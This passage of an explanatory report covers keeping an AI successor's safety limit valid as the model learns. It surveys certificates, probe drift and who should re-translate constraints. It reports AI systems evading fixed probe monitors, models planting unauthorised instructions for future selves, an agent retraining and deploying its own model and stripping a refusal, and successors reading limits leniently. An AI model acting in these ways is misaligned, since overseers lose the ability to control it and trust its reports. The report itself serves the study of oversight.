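where E_P is the average over P. The region contains infinitely many settings, so nobody can test them one by one. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues instead give each weight a range and calculate the range of outputs that could result. For example, if an input of 2 passes through a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the output is between 1.8 and 2.2. A second such weight widens the range to between 1.62 and 2.42, and after ten it runs from about 0.7 to 5.2. In a real network the calculation also ignores many of the connections between these numbers, so the calculated range is wider than the true one, increasingly so in deep networks. If even the worst output in the range is acceptable, every setting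 in the region is safe.

The developers have only a sample of cases from P, so they need a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 independent held-out cases and 99% confidence, a standard inequality gives a margin of about 4.8 percentage points. To certify an error rate of at most 10%, they would need a worst-case error of at most 5.2% on the sample.

The resulting guarantee holds whatever the new training data are, even if an attacker chose them, but it doesn't promise that the model can learn anything. A region that contains only the current weights is safe, but a model confined to it never changes. In one test on handwritten digits, a network restricted to a certified region reached only 20% accuracy on its second task. When the researchers used examples of that task to decide where to leave room for change, accuracy rose to 73% on average. Developers can't supply such examples for a discovery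 they haven't foreseen.

The method has also not yet certified anything like a full language model. The digit network had two convolutional layers and one dense layer. For hate speech and sentiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the language models fixed and certified a single linear layer that classified their outputs. In deeper networks, loose bounds can leave the early layers with almost no room to change. The approach may suit regulated products sooner. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, has outlined how medical device makers can plan model updates if they show beforehand that the updates are safe.

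The main difficulty for the 10-machine limit is that the certificate covers average error on the original cases, none of which includes a rented machine. The successor could also learn about suppliers from a note in its memory without ever leaving the region. The credentials rule would then be out of date even though the certificate remained true.

Somebody also has to enforce the region. If the successor helps write its own training code, a later version of the code might omit the step that moves the weights back. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the general point that when a system revises how it improves itself, people must recheck earlier guarantees. It treats whether such guarantees survive long sequences of updates as an open question.

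### Penalties that hold features in place

A penalty is easier to apply to a large model. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) record how a model represents harmful prompts before further training, then penalise changes to those representations during training. They find the relevant features with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The penalty is the mean squared distance between the features' current and original values on harmful prompts.

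The method combines a penalty on changes in activations with a restriction on changes in weights because neither is enough by itself. Suppose one step in a network multiplies an activation of 3 by a weight of 2, which gives 6. The output becomes 8 if training changes only the activation, to 4, and 7.5 if it changes only the weight, to 2.5. The restriction removes the part of each weight change that would alter a layer's output on the stored harmful prompts, as long as the inputs to that layer stay the same. The penalty is meant to keep those inputs roughly the same.

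In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the combination consistently produced the least harmful output of the methods compared, with little loss of accuracy on the new task. This is good empirical evidence but not a guarantee, because a penalty only discourages a change, and training may still make the change if it improves performance enough. The supporting argument also assumes that changes are small. In the example above, adding the two separate effects predicts an output of 9.5, but the true output when both change is 10. That gap could matter more as revisions accumulate.

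Limiting how far a model's parameters and internal representations move can also fail to preserve its safety behaviour. Lu, Sha and colleagues found in *Safety Anchor* (2026) that a model can lose this behaviour even when both change very little. A certificate avoids this weakness for the cases it covers because it bounds the error itself rather than the distance moved.

### Why freezing the successor doesn't settle the matter

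The most extreme way to limit learning is to stop it. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) argues that fixed systems are not a safer alternative, because the world around them changes. A system's surroundings change both through its own actions and for reasons outside its control. People revise its goals, and it eventually meets situations that its training didn't include. A fixed system then gets worse until it fails or somebody steps in, and both outcomes carry risks.

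The machine limit could fail in this way without the successor learning anything. Suppose the company reorganises its computers so that each credential gives access to a pool of 20 machines. A frozen successor with credentials for 8 pools could then use 160 machines, but they would still count as 8 under the rule.

Behdin and colleagues' evidence is mostly about performance. Lyft earned more than $30 million a year in additional revenue from a system that learned from live results how to match drivers with riders. Even a robot arm that repeats one task loses accuracy as its joints wear. These cases show that a frozen system can become worse at its job, but they don't show that a learning system is safer. Lyft validated its system by alternating between policies in live use before releasing it worldwide, and Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy ready in case a learning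 system behaves unexpectedly. Their argument does establish that developers who freeze both the successor and the rule still have to check that the rule fits the world.

### An experiment with fixed and renewed probes

Renewing the translation can keep the rule matched to the successor's concepts as they change. But each renewal may introduce a mistake, and the rule may also adapt to changes it shouldn't accommodate. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study by researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, is the most direct experiment so far. It compares fixed and renewed probes on models that were changing throughout.

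The researchers used two models that would comply with harmful requests: a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse, and an early Mistral model with no built-in moderation. They first fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. Over 50 training steps, each model then wrote new answers, the probes scored its activations, and the researchers adjusted the model so that the probes would score those activations as harmless. A second term in the training objective discouraged changes in how the model handled ordinary requests.

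In one version, the researchers never changed the probes. In another, they kept fitting the existing probes after every step, using the model's current activations on the original labelled answers. In a third, they discarded the probes after every step and fitted new ones from scratch. They measured harmful help on a scale from 0 to 1. At the end, they fitted a new probe to see whether it could still detect harmfulness. The AUROC figures below are for training against a single linear probe.

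| Treatment of the probe | Harmful help from the model | AUROC of a new probe (Mistral, Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | High | 0.88, 0.89 |
| Never changed | Stayed above 0.40 | 0.88, 0.90 |
| Updated after each step | Fell substantially | 0.87, 0.90 |
| Refitted from scratch after each step | Similar to updating | 0.88, 0.90 |

With fixed probes, the training signal reached its target, but the models kept helping with harmful requests. Renewing the probes prevented this, and updating the old probe worked about as well as fitting a new one from scratch. Refitting from scratch, however, made harmfulness harder to detect in some of the later layers.

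The probes' geometry helps explain the result. A linear probe is a direction in activation space, and the renewed probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees during training. At 90 degrees, the new direction has no component along the old one. The fixed probes failed for a simpler reason. Harmful and harmless answers remained separate, but both groups shifted in the same direction until the harmful ones had crossed the probe's threshold. This failure resembles that of the monitor that kept a good AUROC while missing more than half the harmful prompts it used to catch.

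The researchers also tested this approach on honesty in Qwen3, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, by measuring how often it avoided contradicting its own stated beliefs under pressure. Its score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated linear probe, and to 0.75 with 16 probes used together. The answers stayed coherent and often challenged a false premise in the question.

For harmfulness, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of responses from the selected versions trained with updated probes. The models more often changed the subject, wrote something that looked like compliance but contained no usable instructions, or produced garbled text, which was especially common with Mistral. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama model explained that a "bomb" is an exceptionally delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. In one such harmless answer, a new probe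 still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The labels distinguished harmful text from harmless text, so the training did not specify what a good answer to a harmful request would be.

In this experiment, the researchers trained the models against the probes, so training favoured any change that lowered the scores, whether or not behaviour improved. A successor that is learning about suppliers has no such pressure on the representation its monitor reads, so the experiment probably overstates how quickly a fixed rule fails in ordinary use. The machine limit is closer to the experiment if the successor is rewarded for finishing more jobs, because renting machines then helps it do so without adding to the count. But the labels stayed fixed, as in the earlier tests of monitors, so the results concern encoding drift and not splintering.

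Some evidence comes from models that weren't trained against a probe. Shire and Kim describe concurrent work that carried fixed probes through the later training of two models, OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B, and compared them with probes refitted at each stage. Most of the gap between the two appeared after supervised training on example answers. Preference training and reinforcement learning added less. Realignment without labels closed much of the gap but sometimes did worse than leaving the old probe alone. These results support renewing the translation after a large change in training, but they don't imply that every small revision requires it.

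### Which version to translate from

If the successor has revised its model 20 times, the developers can translate the constraint from the previous version or from the parent's original. Translating from the previous version looks easier because neighbouring models have more in common. Armstrong shows that doing so can also settle a question that the original constraint left open.

In Armstrong's example, every red object in the training data is a cube and every blue one is an egg. The system's model contains only colour, and its reward counts red objects. The system then moves to a wider world in which colour and shape vary independently. Because its model still contains only colour, the only natural way to carry the reward over is to keep counting red objects. Later it adds shape to the model, and the reward still counts red objects. Each step is natural, but if we go directly from the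 training data to the final model, the reward could just as well count cubes, and we can't tell from the data which was meant.

The order of discoveries can determine what a constraint covers in the same way. If the successor tracks only credentials when it first encounters the supplier's rented machines, a chain of renewals will carry the credentials rule forward and exclude those machines. If it tracks only where its work runs, the chain will include them. In both cases, nobody would have decided whether the constraint should cover the machines. Armstrong therefore recommends looking for splits by comparing each new model directly with the original training environment.

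Small errors can also accumulate over repeated renewals. Suppose each renewal loses 2% of the cases that the previous version still classified correctly. If the losses are independent and never cancel, 0.98²⁰, or about 67%, of the cases are still classified correctly after 20 renewals. If every renewal instead fails on the same difficult 2%, the total loss stays at 2%. If each renewal flips a random 2% of yes-or-no answers, later mistakes can reverse earlier ones, and about 72% of the answers are correct after 20 renewals.

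De Blanc's corridor shows the effect on a small scale. One round trip from old location 2 to the new model and back ends at location 2 about 85% of the time. Two round trips end there about 74% of the time, slightly more than 0.85² (about 72%), because some of the probability that moved to location 3 comes back. Trips that start at either end of the corridor always return there, however many are made. Accumulated error is therefore likely to do the most damage to concepts that were already vague.

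Retranslating from the original avoids a chain of translations but has to bridge a wider gap. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) examines this trade-off in a related problem, in which a classifier must cope with data that change gradually. The researchers trained a classifier to label the gender of high school students in photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photographs from those years but only 75% accurate on photographs from 1969 to 1973. They then had it label newer photographs and train on its own labels. Its accuracy rose only to 77% when it went straight to the newest photographs, but to 84% when it worked through the intervening years in order.

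Smaller steps helped there, although errors can grow quickly in the worst case. Kumar and colleagues construct examples in which a measure of error that runs from 0 to 1 starts at 0.01 and reaches 0.5 within 14 steps, even with unlimited unlabelled data. He, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, prove a much less pessimistic bound under milder assumptions. If a classifier starts with error ε₀ and takes T steps, with n unlabelled examples at each, its final error is at most ε₀ plus terms that grow in proportion to

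TΔ + T/√n + 1/√(nT)

(ignoring logarithmic factors). Here Δ is the average distance between the data at successive steps, so TΔ is the total distance travelled. The middle term grows with the number of steps and the last one shrinks, so there is a best number of steps. *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild* (2021) found a similar pattern with altered images. When the total amount of training was fixed, more steps improved accuracy up to a point, after which ordinary self-training got worse rapidly. Accumulated errors or the smaller amount of training at each step may explain the decline.

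The distance term is useful for analyzing a successor whose concepts change back and forth. Suppose it adopts a new way of representing machines in March and returns to roughly the old one in June. A chain of renewals accumulates error from both changes, whereas a translation made in June directly from the original covers only a short distance.

Developers don't have to rely on self-training, because they can keep the parent's model and the reference cases. They can start each search from the latest translation and judge the result against those originals. The ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers did much the same when they updated their probes, starting each time from the latest weights but always using the original labels. *SAHOO* (2026), a proposed safeguard for AI systems that improve themselves, similarly measures drift from the initial model so that small changes between cycles don't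 add up unnoticed.

Once a concept has split, the reference for each renewal should be the original constraint together with every later decision about its meaning. If the developers decide in March that rented machines count, a renewal in June that uses only the cases from handoff will leave the question open again or, worse, lead to a different answer. Developers should not give the same authority to a previous translation that a program made and nobody has examined.

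### How often to check and renew

How often developers need to check the translation depends on how often the system is revised and how likely each revision is to break the translation. Suppose each revision has an independent 1% chance of breaking it. The chance of at least one break in 30 unchecked revisions is then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. To keep that chance below 5%, the developers would have to check after every five revisions.

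| Time between revisions | Time for 30 revisions | Time for 5 revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 hours | About 2 days | 7.5 to 10 hours |
| 5 hours | About 6 days | About 1 day |
| 1 month | 2.5 years | 5 months |

The first row matches Cursor Tab, a feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. According to Behdin and colleagues, it handles more than 400 million requests a day, and its developers collect data and release a new version every 1.5 to 2 hours. The second row matches the Cursor coding model described earlier. On that schedule, there would be about a one-in-four chance at each weekly check that the translation had broken since the previous check. Any such break would have been there for about three days on average.

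The 1% is only an illustration. Duan found large drops in 43% of fine-tuned test cells, so leaving a probe unchecked through even one such update would be unwise. A five-hour revision may change much less. Revisions also aren't fully independent, because the system may learn from the same news or the same group of users in several revisions in a row.

Developers can check the translation often without renewing it often. Suppose each renewal has a 0.5% chance of introducing a mistake. Renewing after each of 30 revisions gives a 14% chance of at least one faulty renewal. If the developers check after every revision but renew only when they find a break, they can expect to renew 0.3 times in 30 revisions, and the chance of a faulty renewal falls to about 0.15%. This assumes the check finds every break. If it misses one in five, the chance of an undetected break over the same period is about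 6%.

How long a translation error lasts depends on which version the developers translate from. An error lasts until the next renewal if they return to the original each time, but if they translate from the previous translation, the next renewal starts from the faulty version. Frequent renewal is therefore less risky when each new version is translated from the original, and developers who have lost the parent's model or the reference cases have a reason to renew less often.

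### When each policy fits

A fixed rule suits a constraint whose terms can't change much, such as a cap on spending or on the number of outgoing commands. It also suits a successor that forgets what it has learned at the end of each session, if nothing it can do within a session would be disastrous. When attackers are likely to interfere with renewals, even a somewhat inaccurate fixed rule may be better, as long as someone checks that it still serves its purpose.

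Limiting the successor's learning makes sense when preserving old behaviour matters more than acquiring new abilities and developers know roughly what the successor will need to learn. This approach suits a medical classifier that must handle images from a few more hospitals. It is a poor fit for a general-purpose agent with a memory and web access, because developers would have to restrict both its weights and what it reads and stores. Certificates are most practical when only a small part of the model changes.

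Renewing the translation is better for a successor that must keep learning about the things the constraint concerns. Renewal requires a version of the parent that still runs, reference cases that the successor can't alter, and people who can decide what the constraint means when a concept splits. If those people take a week to answer and the successor changes every five hours, the developers will need to slow its learning or hold it to the strictest reading of the constraint while they wait.

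Developers can also combine the policies. For the 10-machine limit, they could hold the successor's new memory entries for review until a check passes. Whenever a check fails, they could renew the definition of control from the handoff cases and later decisions. A fixed spending cap would restrict what the successor could rent even if the renewed definition were wrong.

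## Who should carry out the re-translation

If a check finds that the credentials rule no longer fits, the developers need a new one. The successor could write it, or the parent could if the developers kept a version that still runs. A team of people could also write it using interpretability tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network represents. Or the developers could give the work to a separate AI system or to a fixed procedure like the ones that refit old probes.

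| Candidate | Understands the new concepts? | Gains from a lax reading? | Speed | Is itself changing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | Usually better than the others | Yes, if the limit blocks its work | Minutes | Yes |
| Parent | No | Probably not | Minutes | No, unless somebody retrains it |
| People with tools | In part | Sometimes, through their employer | Days | Slowly |
| Separate AI system | In part | Not directly | Minutes to hours | Yes, if its developer updates it |
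| Fixed procedure | No | No | Minutes | No |

The parent's answer about a rented machine might depend on how the developers describe it, even though the parent drew the original line between machines under its control and all others. The developers would have to describe the machine in the parent's terms, perhaps as one that runs every job it receives but rejects any change to its software, and the parent never had to settle such a case. Teaching it about suppliers first doesn't solve this, because its concept of control could then split just as the successor's did. The developers would then have to interpret the parent as well as the successor.

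People know more about why the limit exists, but they are slow. If a review takes two days and the successor changes every five hours, it will go through nine or ten versions before the reviewers finish. Their tools also work best on properties that somebody has already thought to look for. And they aren't always neutral, since a company that sells the successor's work loses money when the limit stops a job.

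A separate AI system is much faster, and recent work suggests that it can work directly on another network's internals. *'Like gene editing for neural networks'* (Franzen, 2026) describes how MIT researchers had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directly edit the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. In the best case, editing about 0.016% of the weights raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an agent that the company placed inside a network's training run. The agent reads the network's internal state, identifies what the network is failing to learn, and changes the data, the objective, the update rule or the architecture.

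These results don't transfer easily to a safety limit. The editing system can use a mathematics score to check whether an edit helped, but no score can show whether rented machines should count. Astra was also far more capable than the model it edited. A successor may be the most capable system its developers have, in which case any separate translator would be weaker.

A fixed procedure has no stake in the outcome and doesn't change. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, proposes one for agents that modify themselves. The base model stays frozen, and the agent can change only the software around the model and a small add-on that steers it. A gate admits each change only if it passes a statistical test, and counts the risk of a mistake against a fixed budget. A simple way to keep such a budget is to allow a 2.5% chance of wrongly admitting the first change,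 1.25% for the second, and to keep halving the allowance for each later change. The total chance of wrongly admitting a change then stays below 5%, however many the agent proposes.

The gate's reliability depends on its test. Sengupta points out that in a self-evolving agent, the policy being revised also produces the data and the evaluator. Storing the reference cases out of the successor's reach would solve part of that problem. But all four rules for "under control" fit those cases, so a gate that tested only on them would accept any of the four.

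### The argument for the successor

The successor seems the obvious translator, for this reason:

1. Only the successor fully grasps its new concepts.
2. Whoever translates a constraint into a set of concepts must fully grasp them.
3. So the successor must do the translating.

The first premise is false in the machine example. Paying a supplier for computing was new to the successor, but its developers had known about the practice for years. They overlooked it because they didn't know the successor had learned of it. The premise is more plausible for a concept that people lack, such as an unfamiliar way of grouping financial transactions that predicts fraud. Even then, a model can use a distinction to make predictions but describe it badly, so "fully grasps" may overstate even the successor's understanding.

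The second premise, that a translator must understand the concept, is false for encoding drift. De Blanc's search compares how two models behave and doesn't require knowing what their states mean. Realignment likewise repairs a probe by matching activations, without labels.

An outsider can also learn a lot by intervening. Suppose an evaluator who has never heard of suppliers puts a copy of the successor in a simulated company, revokes all its credentials, and asks whether it still expects its jobs to finish. At handoff, the successor would have answered no. If the copy now answers yes, the evaluator knows that the successor has a way to run jobs without credentials, and can watch what the copy does next to learn more.

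This takes many more tests when one resource can substitute for another. If the successor could pay the supplier with either money or work, removing only one of them would change nothing, so the evaluator has to remove resources in pairs as well. With 20 resources, removing each one takes 20 tests and removing every pair takes another 190. The evaluator also can't remove a resource that isn't on the list. Knowing what to list requires some understanding of the new concepts, which gives the successor an advantage.

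The successor should help with the re-translation because it can list the ways it knows to get a computation run and explain how they differ. It doesn't follow that it should choose the rule. A translator also has to understand the constraint, and the successor may know less about the constraint's purpose than the people who set it. Similarly, a company prepares its own tax return because it understands its accounts better than the tax office does, but it doesn't decide what counts as income.

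### Leniency and honest error

If its training rewards finished jobs, the successor has a reason to read its limit narrowly. It can keep its 30 rented machines under the credentials rule, but would have to give up most of them under the rule about directing work.

A successor may translate a constraint wrongly because it misunderstood the constraint's purpose, described its own concepts badly, or was deliberately lenient. More examples or a second attempt by the same system can correct a misunderstanding. If the leniency is deliberate, a second attempt will probably be lenient too, and more examples will mainly teach the successor which readings the developers will notice.

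Honest errors can end up mostly on the lax side, as deliberate ones would, because developers find strict errors more easily. Suppose the successor makes 20 honest mistakes, 10 too strict and 10 too lax. The strict ones block jobs, so users complain and the developers correct nine of them. Nobody complains about the lax ones, so the developers find and correct only one. Nine of the 10 remaining mistakes are lax, although the successor had no preference for either kind. Training can have a similar effect. If versions that happen to read the limit narrowly finish more jobs and earn more reward, later versions will also read it narrowly, without anything resembling an intention to cheat.

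The developers could look for bias by reversing the successor's incentive. They could give a copy of it the same definition of control, but let its budget grow with the number of machines it controls. If the copy counts rented machines and the successor, working under the limit, does not, something other than the meaning of "control" is affecting the answer. A system that recognises the comparison could give consistent answers on purpose, so agreement would be weaker evidence than disagreement.

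There is some evidence that models try to influence how later versions of themselves behave. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that during training at OpenAI, some models put unauthorised instructions into the summaries they would later use to resume long tasks. A translated constraint is also a text that one state of a system writes and a later state reads.

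Training the successor to interpret its limits faithfully would help, but it may not be precise enough. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governable Individuals*, summarise experiments in which they taught agents to refuse particular actions. The agents, ranging from small open models to some of the most capable ones, became more cautious in general but did not learn the operator's specific rule. Qin and colleagues use this to argue for controls outside the learned model, and disclose that they have built such a system. Even so, general caution would not be enough for a successor to determine whether a rented machine counts.

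### An agent that replaced its own model

A successor working on an unrelated task could also change the system that interprets the constraint. The clearest demonstration is *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, which the AI security company Irregular published in September 2026. Irregular ran an open-weights model (one whose weights anyone can download and alter) in two roles. One copy powered an application that turned plain-language requests into an invented query language, and another powered a coding agent that maintained the application.

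The application initially got none of the test queries right. Irregular told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The agent could edit the application's code and had access to the weights, training tools and the means to deploy a new model. The instructions did not mention training. The agent traced the wrong outputs to the shared model, trained that model further, and deployed the new version, which then powered the application and every future instance of the agent.

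Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had the weights and training tools, and less often when the application had a clear fix in its ordinary code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested training, though they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

Irregular also showed that such an update can have effects beyond the repair. In one demonstration, a retrained model memorized sensitive information and could later reproduce it without the original source. In another, the update removed a learned refusal. Both changes reached every service and agent that used the shared model.

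These experiments show that an agent can change its own successor without any interest in escaping a limit. An agent told to fix slow computing jobs might retrain the model that determines what counts as a machine under control, and nobody would have asked for a new translation. Irregular notes that training a model and deploying one may each be permitted even though nobody has authorised the combination. The experiments were controlled and ran in an environment that made retraining possible, so they don't show how often deployed agents change their successors.

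Agents are also getting better at this work. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports experiments where a language model edits its own weights and repairs a damaged copy of itself. A successor with that ability could repair encoding drift quickly, but it would need write access to the weights that the constraint depends on. That is a lot to grant for a repair that a fixed procedure can often do.

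### When the developers no longer make the last change

Reflection can also change how a successor interprets its constraint. An agent that works for months has to decide which subgoals are worth pursuing, and it may begin to question its original instructions in the same way. It might then replace several values with one simpler principle that seems to explain them, a process the researcher Richard Ngo calls *value systematization*. In the machine example, the successor might conclude that the limit was an instance of a general rule against taking resources that others need. Renting machines that would otherwise sit idle would then seem harmless.

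That reading isn't absurd, and the successor could hold it sincerely. People also unify their values as they learn, sometimes for the better. But nobody who set the limit has agreed to the new principle, which might permit 300 machines as easily as 30.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. An agent can think hard about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers may manage to train agents that don't question their instructions. But conclusions reached through reflection matter more once an agent has lasting memory, because they can affect every later session and any other agent that shares the memory.

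At present, developers usually make the last change to a model, so no later training undoes their safety adjustments. If the model keeps learning from its work, the last change instead comes from whatever behavior is rewarded in that work. An agent rewarded for finishing jobs may drift toward finishing them at the expense of other things. Developers also lose some of the benefit of leaving dangerous material out of the training data, because the agent may come across it later.

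Choosing a trustworthy translator once is not enough to keep a translated constraint valid. The successor might write a fair definition of control at first, then apply the same words more loosely after learning something about what "at my disposal" can mean. Developers could repeat the safety training after each period of learning, so that it is again the last change before the new version goes into service. They could also limit how much the successor can learn between reviews and have it store what it learns as readable text, so that people can find and delete a reinterpretation of the constraint.

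### Repair and decision

Much of the disagreement over who should translate comes from treating two jobs as one. Correcting encoding drift is a technical problem with a right answer, so it makes sense to give it to whichever candidate is fast and accurate. Splintering requires someone to decide what the constraint will cover from now on, and skill at reading neural networks doesn't give anyone the authority to decide that.

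If retraining changes how the successor represents credentials, and the probe that used to find 8 machines now finds 3, an engineer or an automatic procedure can refit the probe until it finds all 8 again, without a manager's approval. But if the company set the limit to cap its exposure to a system that might misbehave, the person responsible for that risk should decide whether 30 rented machines count towards the limit. If an insurer or a regulator required the limit, the company can't decide this alone. Whoever had the authority to impose a constraint should have the authority to reinterpret it, and that may be someone who can't edit the code.

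Qin and colleagues propose a way to enforce this division for robots that keep learning. At deployment, the operator fixes a written commitment stating what the robot is for, what it may not do and what authority it has. The robot can learn freely within the commitment, but widening it requires the operator's cryptographic signature, and a public record shows each change. For example, a robot could learn without a signature that a certain glass shelf flexes and that it should grip lower. If it generalised this into a rule for overriding its grip limits whenever it was unsure, the rule would need the operator's signature.

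To enforce the commitment, a monitor outside the learned model examines each action before it happens. It classifies the action by its effect, such as what it changes or spends, so renaming a forbidden action doesn't get it past the monitor, as it might with a list of forbidden commands. But Qin and colleagues' guarantee depends on the monitor classifying effects correctly, which they treat as an open problem for robots that can take any kind of action. To apply the machine limit, for example, the monitor has to determine whether renting a machine is an expense or an increase in the number of machines under control. The operator's signature protects the definition from the successor but doesn't keep it up to date.

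### How regulators assign the duty

Some existing rules already distinguish changes that a company plans from changes that need a fresh decision. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as tools for ranking job applicants, to undergo a conformity assessment of whether they meet the Act's requirements before they go on the market. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the research organisation Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), explains that a later change is a "substantial modification" if the assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as a new one and needs a new assessment.

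Under Article 43(4) of the Act (*Article 43.4* on myctrl.tools), a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider, the company answerable for the system, determined the change in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Under the Act's explanatory text (*Recital 128* on the European Commission's website), the original assessment must also have covered such changes. CERRE reads this to mean that learning must also stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

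These duties do not apply yet. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg reports in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that they have been postponed to December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028 for those in products already covered by EU safety law.

The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make to its software, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as the device stays within its intended use.

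The same approach would suit the machine limit, even though a system that schedules computing jobs isn't a medical device and might not be high-risk under the AI Act. The developers could state in advance that they will refit the probe after every retraining, which cases they will use, and how much error they will accept. They couldn't have planned for the discovery of suppliers, which they didn't foresee, so that change would go back to whoever approved the limit. A plan that allowed the successor to "update its understanding of control" would avoid the second approval, but it would also permit almost any reading of "control".

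Companies have some incentive to write broad plans. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how much the first assessment covers, because this determines how the burden of later assessments is shared. It is also unclear which changes count as a substantial modification. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, written by practitioners and published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, criticizes the Act's description of the term as vague.

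A planned change to one system can still cause problems in another. In one of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to rate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for deterioration afterwards. The second system uses the first one's ratings to set its alarm thresholds. The maker of the rating system recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But the ratings now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may work less well even though nobody has changed it. A renewed definition of control could have the same effect on any other monitor that uses the successor's count of machines.

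The rules are least clear about changes that no person chose. Under the AI Act, anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its new provider and takes on the provider's duties. This rule works when a company decides to retrain a system it has bought, but it is harder to apply when an agent retrains the model on its own initiative, as in Irregular's experiments. CERRE notes that the rule on changes of purpose also fits poorly when a system's purpose emerges from its own behaviour. The rules for general-purpose models have a gap as well. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, notes that when a company's changes are too small to create a new model, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines specify who must ensure that the changes comply.

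### A division of labour

The developers of the 10-machine system could divide the work by giving each candidate a job it is suited to do. Suppose the successor's memory gains a note that outside suppliers run computing jobs for money. An automatic procedure refits the probe for credentials and runs the stored cases, which all pass. The successor then lists every way it knows to get a computation run, including renting. A separate AI system tests copies of the successor for methods missing from the list. If the parent still runs, the developers can use it to confirm that the original concept never distinguished credentials from the ability to get work done, so they cannot recover an answer from it.

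The rival rules now give different answers about a possible rental, so the procedure holds the successor to the strictest of them and sends the question to a named person. That person decides whether rented machines count, gives a reason, and signs the decision. The procedure then adds new labelled cases and fits the rule to them. The successor can argue for a reading at any point, but it can't edit the rule, the cases, or the record. The developers check the new rule before it takes effect.

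This arrangement depends on somebody noticing that there is a decision to make. An engineer who refits a failed probe may regard the work as maintenance, but if the concept has also split, the engineer has unintentionally chosen between two meanings of "control". Whoever classifies a failure as drift or splintering therefore has much of the power to decide what the constraint means. Treating every failure as a possible split until somebody has compared rival rules on current cases would be safer, but it would slow down many ordinary repairs.

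The separate AI system may miss what the successor leaves out, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of self-improving systems, Wen (2026) names independent validation as one of the field's central constraints. A translator from another company would be more independent, but its owner would need access to the successor's weights, which many developers wouldn't give to a competitor.

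The person who signs each decision is another weak point. If the system sends 100 questions a week and each takes half an hour to consider properly, the reviewer needs 50 hours, more than one person's working week. A tired reviewer will start to approve whatever the successor recommends, and the successor will then be interpreting its own limit, even though a person still signs each decision. The developers could group similar questions, hire more reviewers, or slow the successor's learning until the number of questions is manageable. Slowing the learning would lose the most work, but it is the only option that still helps if the successor keeps making discoveries faster than people can understand them.

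## Checking that a re-translation is right

Suppose the person responsible for the 10-machine limit has decided that rented and idle machines both count. A machine is then under the successor's control if the successor holds its credentials or directs its work. The successor therefore controls 40 machines. An automatic procedure has fitted a rule with this meaning to the successor's current model. Before the rule takes effect, the developers need to check that it picks out the right machines. They can do this in several ways, but the easiest checks miss the most errors.

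### Agreement with the reference cases

The simplest check is to run the new rule on labelled cases and count the mismatches. If p is the rule's true mismatch rate, the chance of no mismatches in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A rule that matches the labels on all 300 cases therefore has a mismatch rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. With 3,000 cases and no mismatches, the bound is about 0.1%.

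This holds only if the cases are a random sample of the situations where the rule will apply, and if nobody used them to fit the rule. Re-translating the rule often also weakens the test. A rule with a 1% mismatch rate has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 cases. If developers re-translate the rule every five hours as the successor changes, they test 20 versions in about four days. If every version has a 1% mismatch rate, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Testing each version on 600 fresh cases lowers that chance to just under 5%.

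A rule can also miss every controlled machine and still have a low mismatch rate, because such machines are rare. If the successor controls 40 machines out of a million, a random sample of 3,000 has an 89% chance of containing none of them. The developers should therefore sample controlled and uncontrolled machines separately and calculate a bound on the mismatch rate for each group. They will have to stage many of the controlled cases in a simulated company, since only 40 real ones exist.

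More cases from handoff would not expose a wrong choice between split concepts, because all four rules for "under control" agree on them.

### Translating there and back

De Blanc's round-trip check translates the parent's terms into the successor's and back, and it needs no labels. It detects a map that merges states the parent distinguished, but it can miss a mistake made consistently in both directions.

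Consider an agent that can "stay" or "switch" in a building with two rooms, A and B, that look exactly alike. In both the parent's model and the successor's, "stay" has the transition matrix I, which leaves the rooms as they are, and "switch" has the matrix S, which exchanges them. The sensor matrix is (1 1), because both rooms always give the same reading. Suppose de Blanc's search returns S for both φ and φ⁻¹.

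| What the developers check | Through the swapped map | What it should be |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction for "stay" | S·I·S = I | I |
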